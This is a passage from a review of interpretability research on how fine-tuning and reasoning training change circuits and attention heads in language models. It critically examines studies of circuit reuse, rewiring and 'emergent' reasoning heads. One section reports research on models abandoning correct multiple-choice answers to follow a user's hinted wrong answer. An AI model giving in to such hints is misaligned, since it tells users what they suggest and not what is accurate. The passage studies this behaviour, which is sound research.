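Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. In one experiment, the original model counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and fine-tuning trains it to count b instead. The researchers can choose training strings that always contain, for example, two more b's than a's. The model can then get every training example right by counting the a's and adding 2, but it would wrongly answer 7 for a string with five a's and one b.

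An old ability is strongly relevant to a new task if a simple transformation of it works in general. Counting a's is only weakly relevant here, because the shortcut fails outside the training data. When the old ability was weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often find the wrapper in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

Three kinds of evidence showed that the old abilities had survived. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model perform the original task again and lose the new one. Linear probes could still read the original answers from the fine-tuned model's activations. Brief training on some of the original data restored the lost ability within a few steps. Language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, behaved similarly.

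This is strong evidence that a model can appear to lose an ability while keeping nearly all of the machinery for it. But the set-up favours reuse, because the researchers deliberately gave the models an old ability that helped with the new task and fine-tuned only with learning rates well below those of pretraining, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Developers commonly fine-tune this way, but the result gives little evidence about cases where the base model has no ability that helps with the new task.

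### Existing heads that became stronger

Instruction tuning strengthens one head in Llama-3.1-8B, head 31 in layer 30 (L30H31), which lowers the logit of "quick" when it attends to that word. Given a prompt to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", the base model ranks "quick" above "swift", while the instruction-tuned version ranks "swift" higher. At the position where the model predicts the adjective, the head's attention to "quick" is 0.37 in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one. Its direct contribution to the logit difference in favor of "swift" over "quick" rises from 2.13 to 5.7.

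L30H31 therefore has the same function in both models, but a stronger effect in the tuned one. Another head in that layer, L30H29, has the opposite effect. It promotes "quick" and its synonyms, and its attention to "quick" falls from 0.17 to 0.03 after fine-tuning. Still, patching the output of L30H31 from the tuned model into the base model closes only about 20% of the gap between them, so most of the improvement comes from other parts of the model. All of these figures were measured on a single sentence.

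Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found the same kind of strengthening across a whole circuit. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, for which earlier research had mapped the model's circuit. In the base model, the correct name's logit was on average 3.55 higher than the repeated name's. This gap rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after 100.

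Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and attribute it to three changes. The name movers, which copy the correct name, attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct one more strongly. Some backup name movers became regular ones. For example, the direct contribution of L10H10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Some heads outside the original circuit also took on roles that other heads already had. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they lower the correct name's logit, and they did not weaken even in long training.

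The researchers also ran the original circuit inside each fine-tuned model. After three passes, its logit lead differed from the newly found circuit's by 2.2 out of 11.50, or 19%. After 100 passes, the difference was 0.41 out of 26.65, or less than 2%, although the new circuit had kept growing. The original heads therefore accounted for almost all of the largest gains.

The amplification may reflect greater confidence more than greater skill. GPT-2 small already favoured the right name by 3.55 logits, making it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, so the model had little left to learn about the task. Further training mostly made it more certain of the same answers, and strengthening the output of existing heads is an easy way to do that.

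### Corrupting a circuit and restoring it

Chhabra and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small to get these sentences wrong. In one dataset, they replaced the final name with a random name that didn't appear in the sentence. After three passes, the model still favoured "Mary" in one test sentence, but "Mary" was only about a third more likely than "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence (their logits were 21.70 and 21.40).

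The damage was mainly in the heads of the original circuit. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, steered them away from both names. The name movers lost their ability to copy the correct name.

In a second dataset, the final name was always the repeated one, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through this data, the originally correct name's average lead over the repeated name had fallen from +3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name and the negative name movers now suppressed it, so the two kinds of head still opposed each other. The S-inhibition heads hardly affected the answer any more. Even training on the opposite behaviour mostly changed what the existing heads did and added little that was new.

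When the researchers retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, performance returned within a few passes. The original mechanism also returned, with the same heads playing their former roles more strongly than before. The researchers found the same damage and recovery in a second GPT-2 small circuit, which compares numbers.

The recovery resembles the quick revival of hidden abilities in Jain and colleagues' models and has a similar explanation. A few passes of fine-tuning move the weights only a short distance, so the old arrangement is probably still the easiest for training to reach. It is less clear whether the corrupted model stored the old mechanism in any stronger sense. Researchers could test this by training a model that never had the circuit on the same task, then comparing how fast it learns and which heads it uses with the corrupted model's recovery.

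### The case for rewiring

Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B had plenty of room to improve. The table shows its accuracy on some of these tasks before and after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 32.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9 | 97.4 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 96.3 |
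| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 92.8 |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0 | 98.6 |

They saved the model at successive checkpoints during training and used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring connections, to find a circuit at each one. They then counted how many nodes (heads and MLP blocks) and how many edges (connections between nodes) had changed since the previous checkpoint:

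change rate = average over checkpoints of (number changed / number in the first circuit) × 100%

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges appeared and disappeared mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by changing the connections among existing components.

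The pattern is consistent, but some of the gap between edges and nodes follows from how circuits are defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose every node has two edges, and each edge has a 30% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. A node then disappears only if it loses both edges, which happens 9% of the time, so edges drop out at more than three times the rate of nodes even though the losses are random. Similarly, a circuit can gain edges without gaining nodes, because a new edge can connect two existing nodes.

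In real circuits, many nodes have far more than two edges, which would widen the gap, but edges of the same node probably tend to change together, which would narrow it. Random turnover could therefore produce a factor of roughly two or three. To show that training preferentially changes connections rather than components, researchers would have to compare the observed factor with one from circuits whose edges they had changed at random.

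The change rate can also overstate how much the circuit has changed. An edge that falls just below the cut-off at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up the same. Wang and colleagues measured how much each circuit's edges changed when they altered the test problems instead of the model. That measurement could serve as a baseline, because only change beyond it would clearly come from training.

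A more basic difficulty is that the first circuit, though faithful, comes from a model that gets most answers wrong. Some edges must therefore differ in the fine-tuned model's circuit, which usually produces the right answer. New edges could mean that fine-tuning built a new mechanism for addition, or that it corrected the information reaching the existing one.

Even these results show signs of reuse. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, only 0.9% of which it had solved before. The circuit for these problems shared 470 of its 1,000 strongest edges with the combined circuits for the two separate operations. Part of that overlap must be common to arithmetic prompts in general, because the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 357 edges with each other. The rest suggests that fine-tuning built the harder skill partly from connections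 that serve the simpler ones.

### Running one model's circuit inside the other

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Their prompts mention a number on a slot machine, then ask an unrelated question with nine possible answers, one of which is that number. They kept the top 5% of edges in each circuit, counted the edges that the base and tuned circuits shared, and ran each model's circuit inside its counterpart.

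The base and tuned circuits shared 64% to 66% of their edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high slot-machine numbers shared 66% to 71%. Judged by overlap alone, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than a different number in the prompt did.

Running the circuits gave a different result. Within one model, the circuit for low numbers worked almost as well on high numbers, and vice versa. Between base and tuned models, circuits often transferred well for high numbers but poorly for low ones. In the base version of Qwen, the model's own circuit for low numbers accounted for 0.917 of the anchor's effect, while the tuned model's circuit accounted for only 0.291. In the tuned version of Llama, the model's own circuit was already weak, at 0.408, and the base model's circuit accounted for 0.166.

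Two circuits that share two-thirds of their edges can thus differ in the few edges that carry most of the effect. The tuned models still used a related mechanism, since circuits from the other version did much better than random sets of edges. Owusu and colleagues used only 100 questions, but they found that most of the structure survived instruction tuning, while the importance of individual connections shifted enough to make a small circuit from one model unreliable in the other.

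Prakash and colleagues and Wang and colleagues may disagree less than they seem to. Three-quarters of the entries in Llama-7B's circuit recurred in Goat-7B's, and Wang and colleagues likewise found that nodes changed relatively little. Prakash and colleagues compared the heads in their circuits, not every connection between them. If they had also compared the connections, they might have reported considerable rewiring in the boxes task too.

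### Does initial skill explain the disagreement?

If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning reuses circuits when the base model can already do the task and builds new ones when it can't. But a base model that fails a task may lack the mechanism, or it may have the mechanism and not use it for that kind of prompt.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, built an example of the second kind. They trained a small transformer on artificial texts that each state several facts about one subject, like encyclopedia entries about landmarks. Then they tested it on the equivalent of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the right continuation is "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. It scored close to zero, even though it had learned the facts.

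After fine-tuning on prompts about one half of the subjects, the model could also answer prompts about the other half. Fine-tuning had not taught it the facts about those subjects, so it must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already stored. The fine-tuning prompts also differed in format from the test.

To see how this could work, Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Two heads produce the answer. The relation head raises the score of every answer of the right type, such as all countries. The subject head lowers the score of every answer that doesn't belong to the subject, so only the right answer ends up with a positive total.

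| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The Parthenon's date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Colosseum's date | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the original training texts, the relation head can attend to a word that states the type of fact. The new prompts have no such word, so the head has to attend to "Canada" and "Italy" instead and make all countries more likely as outputs. Its value and output weights change first, as they learn to link one country with the others. Its query and key weights can't learn anything from the first training step, because the words they responded to are missing. Once the new link exists, they learn to attend to the earlier answers.

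The subject head needs to change much less. Its value and output weights, which hold the facts, can stay unchanged. Only its attention has to adapt slightly, to pick out the most recent of several subjects. The subject head therefore keeps its old function while the other head acquires a new one, in a task on which the model's performance started near zero.

The proof assumes that the model starts with an ideal version of these weights. In a trained model, the two heads' outputs closely matched the predicted ones, although Vasudeva and colleagues note that a different random starting point can lead to a different mechanism. The toy model shows that extensive reuse is possible despite low initial skill, but not how common this is in large models.

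*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best evidence for large models. It examines why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

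Whether fine-tuning seemed to create this behaviour depended on the prompt format. In the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, four of the six base models gave hardly any correct answers, so they had few to abandon. In plain text, base models often followed the hints. On questions that both the base and fine-tuned versions could answer in plain text, fine-tuning made four of the six models significantly less likely to switch.

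The behaviour appeared in the chat format after very little training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints. The model then followed hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, and the eight heads they had found in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama accounted for 54% to 73% of its switched answers. Even without fine-tuning, placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the rate of switching from 22% to 69% on a selected set of questions. The mechanism was therefore almost certainly present before fine-tuning.

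Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the difference lay in the heads' own weights. They copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads back into the fine-tuned models, and the models followed hints about as often as before. The heads must therefore behave differently mainly because of the input they receive from other parts of the model, at least where their key and value weights are also unchanged. In the one model where the researchers copied the key and value weights as well, the result was the same.

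Reinforcement learning at the end of post-training produced a similar change, making hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints from before and after this stage, in the six layers just below the heads that attend to the hinted answer. For hints that suggest an answer outright, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. In one of the models, swapping random sets of layers worked about as well when they included the layer with the most important later head, so the six layers are not the only place where the change takes effect.

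Initial accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether a mechanism exists, particularly when the prompt format is new to the base model. It also doesn't guarantee a stable circuit. The base versions of Qwen and Llama were already susceptible to anchoring, but their small circuits did not always transfer.

The kind and amount of training also matter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at the point where each scores best on the new task. The model trained with reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit. Neither method particularly targeted the heads most important to the base model (the correlations were −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning).

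Much longer training can weaken a model's dependence on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B through its training and measures how necessary its circuit for the Mary and John sentences is. The circuit's necessity was 50% to 70% for most of the first stage, but only 9% to 13% after a final stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. That is far more text than most fine-tuning uses, and the measurement doesn't show what the model relies on instead. Still, the result suggests that the stability of GPT-2 small's circuit under brief fine-tuning may not extend to heavier training.

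Wang and colleagues' tasks would allow a cleaner test of whether low initial skill causes rewiring. Addition and subtraction are the same operations whether the numbers go up to 100 or to 500, but Pythia-1.4B's accuracy before fine-tuning falls from 46.9% on the smaller range to 9.9% on the larger. If low initial skill does cause rewiring, the circuit should change more as the range grows, even after allowing for differences between training runs on the same problems. Wang and colleagues observed that the edges of the fine-tuned circuits became more concentrated for larger ranges, but they did not compare the amount of circuit change with initial accuracy.

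## What does training for reasoning do to attention heads?

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, or by SFT on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. This training changes a model's behaviour so much that it is a natural place to look for new mechanisms.

Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuned models mostly used the same heads as before, but Park and colleagues report that reasoning training makes new, specialised heads emerge. The circuits Park and colleagues found do differ from one kind of training to another, but the evidence that the new heads cause the improvement in reasoning is much weaker.

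### How the researchers identify emergent heads

Park and colleagues start their main experiments from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to solve mathematics problems. They compare it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its large reasoning model R1. They also train copies of the original model on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They train one copy with SFT and another with GRPO, which rewards the better of several sampled answers. Another GRPO run uses GSM8K, which has easier problems.

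EAP-IG finds each model's circuit by comparing two prompts that contain the same problem from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, but begin the answer in different styles. The original model opens its answers with words such as "To solve this problem, we'll", while a reasoning model opens with words such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For each model, the prompt in its own style is the clean one and the prompt in the other style is the corrupted one. Emergent heads are those in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

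Some emergent heads may therefore respond only to the style of the answer. One candidate, L0H8, appears after SFT and after both GRPO runs. Because it is in the first layer, it reads the token embeddings directly, and its output depends only on the tokens in the text and their positions. Such a head could help distinguish "Okay, so" from "To solve", but it can't follow an argument.

Changing only the prompt can also change the circuit. Park and colleagues built a second circuit for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, using the model's own answer but omitting the marker that opens its thinking. The new circuit was more complex and contained many more heads.

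### What each kind of training adds

The original model's circuit for AIME 2024 has 56 heads. The table shows how many heads each kind of training adds.

| Training | Emergent heads | Location | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from R1 | 32 | Early to middle layers | Only the finished model was available |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 | Mostly middle to late layers | Most last until the end of training |
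| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | Spread across layers | Many come and go |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Spread across layers | Many come and go |

The distilled model's circuit has roughly 69 heads. It keeps about two-thirds of the original 56, and nearly half of its heads are new. Méloux and colleagues found that drawing new prompts could replace about 28% of a circuit's connections even when the model stayed the same. They studied other models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that distillation changed the circuit more than chance would. Some of that change may not come from learning to reason, because only one of the two models received instruction tuning. DeepSeek built the distilled model from the version of Qwen2.5-Math without it.

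Park and colleagues followed the other runs by building a circuit every 100 training steps. During SFT, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. They describe this as a search in which training tries out heads and keeps only those that help earn reward. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this contrast between SFT and GRPO and describes the SFT heads as injecting reasoning abilities.

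However, GRPO adjusts the model's weights a little at a time and has no step that tries out a head. A head whose score drifts around the circuit's cut-off will therefore seem to enter and leave the circuit repeatedly, although its role has hardly changed. A shift in the model's style of answering during training could also explain the link with reward, since it could change both the reward and the model's response to the two openings.

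Circuits also gain and lose heads in training without rewards. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads through the pretraining of three models with about a billion parameters each. The heads that first formed the circuit overlapped with the final set by only about a third. To show that GRPO selects heads based on reward, researchers would need to find more turnover than in a run with random rewards.

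SFT and GRPO are harder to compare because their learning rates differed. The SFT run used 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the main GRPO run used 1 × 10⁻⁶, which is 40 times lower. Larger updates would probably bring more heads into the circuit under either method. Park and colleagues also plot a GRPO run at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a fairer comparison with SFT.

When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SFT again added many heads that accumulated, but in early to middle layers instead of middle to late ones. GRPO used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁷, yet after step 500 it too activated many heads across early to middle layers. The researchers hypothesize that Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with, so GRPO had to improve a broad range of skills instead of sharpening a compact circuit. GRPO activated few heads in only one of the two models they trained, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

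### Does removing the heads remove the ability?

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero in each distilled model. For comparison, they separately disabled heads that were only in the original model's circuit and heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME, on the science questions of GPQA, and on AMC, an easier mathematics competition.

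| Distilled model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original circuit only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original circuit only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
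| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues cite the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 as evidence that the emergent heads matter. AIME has 30 problems, so the model solved eight instead of nine. The researchers say they averaged each score over several answers per problem. But every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, and every AMC score to a whole number out of 83, as though the model had answered each problem once.

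Scores based on one answer per problem vary a great deal. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with AIME 2024 among the most variable benchmarks. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points for a model that scored 27.7 on AIME 2024, with each score averaged over eight answers per problem. With one answer per problem, the standard deviation would be about 2.0 × √8, or 5.7 points, which is near the low end of the earlier range. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

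By that standard, the only convincing changes in the table's AIME scores are the falls to zero. Disabling the emergent heads in the 7B model raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3, but this doesn't show that the heads were harmful. Disabling either of the other two groups raised the score by about as much, and all three gains are measured from the same starting score. If the intact model happened to score low on that run, all three gains would appear even if disabling the heads had no real effect.

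AMC has more problems and its scores vary less. In the 1.5B model, disabling the emergent heads lowered the AMC score by 7.2 points, while disabling heads from the original circuit lowered it by 13.2. On GPQA, the losses were 1.5 and 6.5 points. The heads that had dropped out of the circuit therefore seem to have mattered more than the ones that had joined it, which is the opposite of what the researchers' account predicts.

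Zero ablation can badly damage a small model. Disabling the TriviaQA heads as a group removed every right answer on all four tests, so a large drop on mathematics problems doesn't mean that a head specialises in reasoning. *CircuitLens* (2026) addresses this by disabling heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both 50 very hard problems and 50 one-step sums. A head counts as sensitive to reasoning only if it matters more on the hard problems, but the paper doesn't claim to have verified the causal pathway.

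Park and colleagues also disabled the groups in the original models, which tests more directly whether the heads are new. If the emergent heads did nothing before distillation, disabling them in the original model should have no effect. In the 1.5B original model, disabling the emergent heads lowered the AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6, a relative loss of 7.5%, compared with 10.9% in the distilled model. These heads seem to have contributed before distillation, though distillation may have made them somewhat more important.

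The evidence is even stronger for the heads that emerged during SFT. Disabling about ten of them reduced scores on AIME 2024, AMC and the MATH collection of competition problems to almost zero. The baseline scores in the results table (13.3, 38.5 and 56.0) are the original model's, so the researchers appear to have disabled the heads in that model. If they did, the original model already relied on these heads to solve these problems, and it makes little sense to call them new.

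Having more emergent heads also doesn't mean a model is better. After SFT, the model solved some problems it had previously missed, but failed on more that it had previously solved. On one AIME problem about complex numbers, the original model finds the right answer, 540. The SFT model also reaches 540, but keeps checking its work and ends with a wrong answer. The GRPO model makes a sign error halfway through. On a problem about walking speeds, however, the original model repeats the same equations endlessly, while both trained versions find the right answer, 204 minutes.

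AIME 2024 may not measure only reasoning. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), some models can complete half of its problem statements from memory, because the text was in their training data. A head could therefore affect AIME scores by helping the model recall a problem.

A more convincing test would average many answers per problem. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averaging 32 answers reduced the standard deviation on AIME 2024 to about one point. With that precision, researchers could compare the emergent heads with random heads from the same layers, in both the original and trained models.

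### Making heads stronger or weaker

If emergent heads are responsible for a new ability, strengthening them in the original model might produce some of that ability without training. Park and colleagues tried this by multiplying the outputs of chosen heads by 1.3. They also halved the outputs of heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K.

| Change to the original model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
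|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads × 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

GRPO training raised all three scores within 100 to 200 steps, to about 20 on AIME, 43 on AMC and 67 on MATH. Strengthening the GRPO heads afterward raised only the MATH score, and halving their strength raised it more.

The researchers interpret the results as a trade-off, in which heads that help with AIME reduce performance on other tests. The effect of halving the heads' strength fits this interpretation, but strengthening them should then have improved the AIME result. Instead, both changes reduced the number of AIME problems solved from four to one. It would also be odd if the heads' original strength were almost the worst possible for MATH. Variation between runs or a change in the form of the answers seems at least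 as likely an explanation.

The heads may still play a role despite this failure, because training can change which tokens a head attends to and the direction of its output, while scaling changes only the output's size. Patching the trained heads' outputs into the original model would test the trained change directly.

### Switching thinking off

Qwen3-8B can answer with thinking on, writing out its reasoning first, or with thinking off. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when thinking was on. The circuits with thinking off largely overlapped with those with thinking on, but also contained many additional heads. The researchers suggest that the model uses these heads to make up for the missing reasoning. They then disabled some of the additional heads or halved their outputs.

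| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Off, extra heads disabled | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Off, extra heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Disabling the heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 (from nine problems to eleven). The model also solved two more problems on AIME 2025, but five fewer on AMC. Halving the strength of the same heads lowered the AIME 2024 score to 20.0, although a milder version of a helpful change would normally help a little. These results don't establish that the additional heads hurt performance.

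The model with disabled heads compared less favourably with the intact model when Park and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and measured the chance that at least one was right. As the number of answers grew, the intact model stayed slightly ahead. When they instead followed the answers in the order the model wrote them, the model with disabled heads led only for the first one or two. They suggest that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model explore more approaches over many.

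The prompt is another possible explanation. With thinking off, it contains an empty thinking block, and Zhu and colleagues found that a few heads attending to this block are mostly responsible for keeping Qwen3 models from reasoning at length. Some of the additional heads may only be attending to the block. Disabling them could lead the model to write more reasoning in its answer, which might improve its AIME score. Comparing the length of the answers with and without these heads would be an easy check.

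### Heads that return to key sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, started from what heads attend to during reasoning instead of from circuits. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten hard mathematics problems. For each head, they measured how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate this attention on a few sentences.

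The measure is kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. If all of a head's attention to 100 sentences goes to one of them, the kurtosis is 98. If ten sentences share it equally, the kurtosis is about 8. Multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't change the kurtosis, so a head with 99% of its attention on the first token of the prompt can still have high kurtosis if the remaining 1% goes to only a few sentences.

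Heads that scored highly on one half of the problems tended to score highly on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads also favoured similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though randomly chosen heads reached 0.45. The favoured sentences were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work. Calculations received much less attention. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text also affects these scores.

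To see what reasoning training had changed, the researchers gave the same solutions to the base model. The top heads in the reasoning model paid 1.8 times as much attention to the most favoured sentences as those in the base model. But they found no difference between the distilled Llama-8B and its base model. Distillation from R1 therefore does not always narrow attention, even though both distilled models reason at length.

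They also ran a better-controlled ablation than Park and colleagues did. The model answered each of 32 problems 16 times, and the control disabled the same number of heads in each layer. With no heads disabled, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads disabled, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Other heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 receiver heads had no significant effect, and neither did disabling 128 other heads. When 512 heads were disabled, the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.02), so receiver heads do seem to matter more than others. The difference is modest, though, since disabling the other heads caused a drop about three-quarters as large, and each set of 512 made up more than a quarter of the model's heads.

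*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) also found that a reasoning model needs some heads more than others. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the paper's method learns which heads need this full store for the model to reason well. The researchers could shrink the store by 20% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The critical heads were not the same as retrieval heads, which look up information in long texts. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes heads in distilled R1 models that attend from the final answer back to the reasoning. Both findings come from models already trained to reason, so they can't show whether that training created the heads.

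In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on solutions from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They ran both models on 128 of the teacher's solutions and ranked the sentences by the attention they received from each model's own receiver heads. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between teacher and student rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general exam questions.

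Most of the agreement between student and teacher about which sentences to focus on existed before distillation, although the models come from different families. The overlap between their five top-ranked sentences then grew by only about half a sentence. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits its focus from the teacher, but both models may favour certain sentences because of their wording or position, and training on any similar mathematical text might have increased the agreement as much.

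### Heads that check an answer

The clearest link between particular heads and a reasoning skill comes from a much narrower task, CountDown. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40 (40 × 14 / 20). In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task by reinforcement learning. The trained model tries one combination after another and labels each "this works" or "not 28". This regular format lets the researchers examine the exact moment when the model judges an answer.

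At that moment the model can compare its result with the target in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the result was right. These heads' outputs activate neurons in later MLP blocks, and some of those neurons promote words such as "success". When the researchers disabled the 33 heads, the model almost always failed to identify a right answer and kept generating attempts. Disabling only three, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. As a baseline, they also disabled random sets of 33 and three heads.

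The base model could also solve the task when given five worked examples in the prompt. Disabling the 33 heads almost always disrupted its checking, although the model sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Disabling the three heads disrupted checking less often than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

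The first part of that conclusion is well supported, because the same 33 heads matter in both models. The second part is less certain, because the researchers chose the three heads for their effect in the trained model. We would expect them to work better there, and a different three might work just as well in the base model. Even in the trained model, other ways of scoring heads produced different small groups that also disabled checking.

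Checking is also less concentrated in a general reasoning model. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a similar effect required 351 of the 1,920 heads. Even then, the model usually rejected the right answer at first but then corrected itself.

### Does reinforcement learning change fewer heads?

Other researchers have compared kinds of training without reproducing the contrast that Park and colleagues found. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions. SFT shrank the circuit from 297 of the model's 576 heads to about 265, while reinforcement learning left it at about 296. The SFT circuit kept 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the reinforcement-learning circuit kept 68%.

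With circuits this large, chance accounts for much of the overlap. A random selection of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and one of 296 would include 51%. Reinforcement learning preserved clearly more of the circuit than chance would, but SFT exceeded chance by only about six percentage points.

The design also makes it hard to credit reinforcement learning with preserving the circuit. In the paper's plot of training, SFT keeps 63.5% of the original heads after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning goes from 69.8% to 72.5%. According to the paper's description of its method, reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. If so, some original heads must have left the circuit during SFT and returned later. But the plot starts both methods from a complete original circuit.

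*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) used edge attribution patching to compare several families of models before and after reinforcement learning, and found broader changes. Activation along the connections became stronger on average and more varied. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. A broad increase can still look like a few new heads joining the circuit. If a head needs a score of 0.10 to count as part of the circuit and every score rises by 10%, only heads that started between about 0.091 and 0.10 will join.

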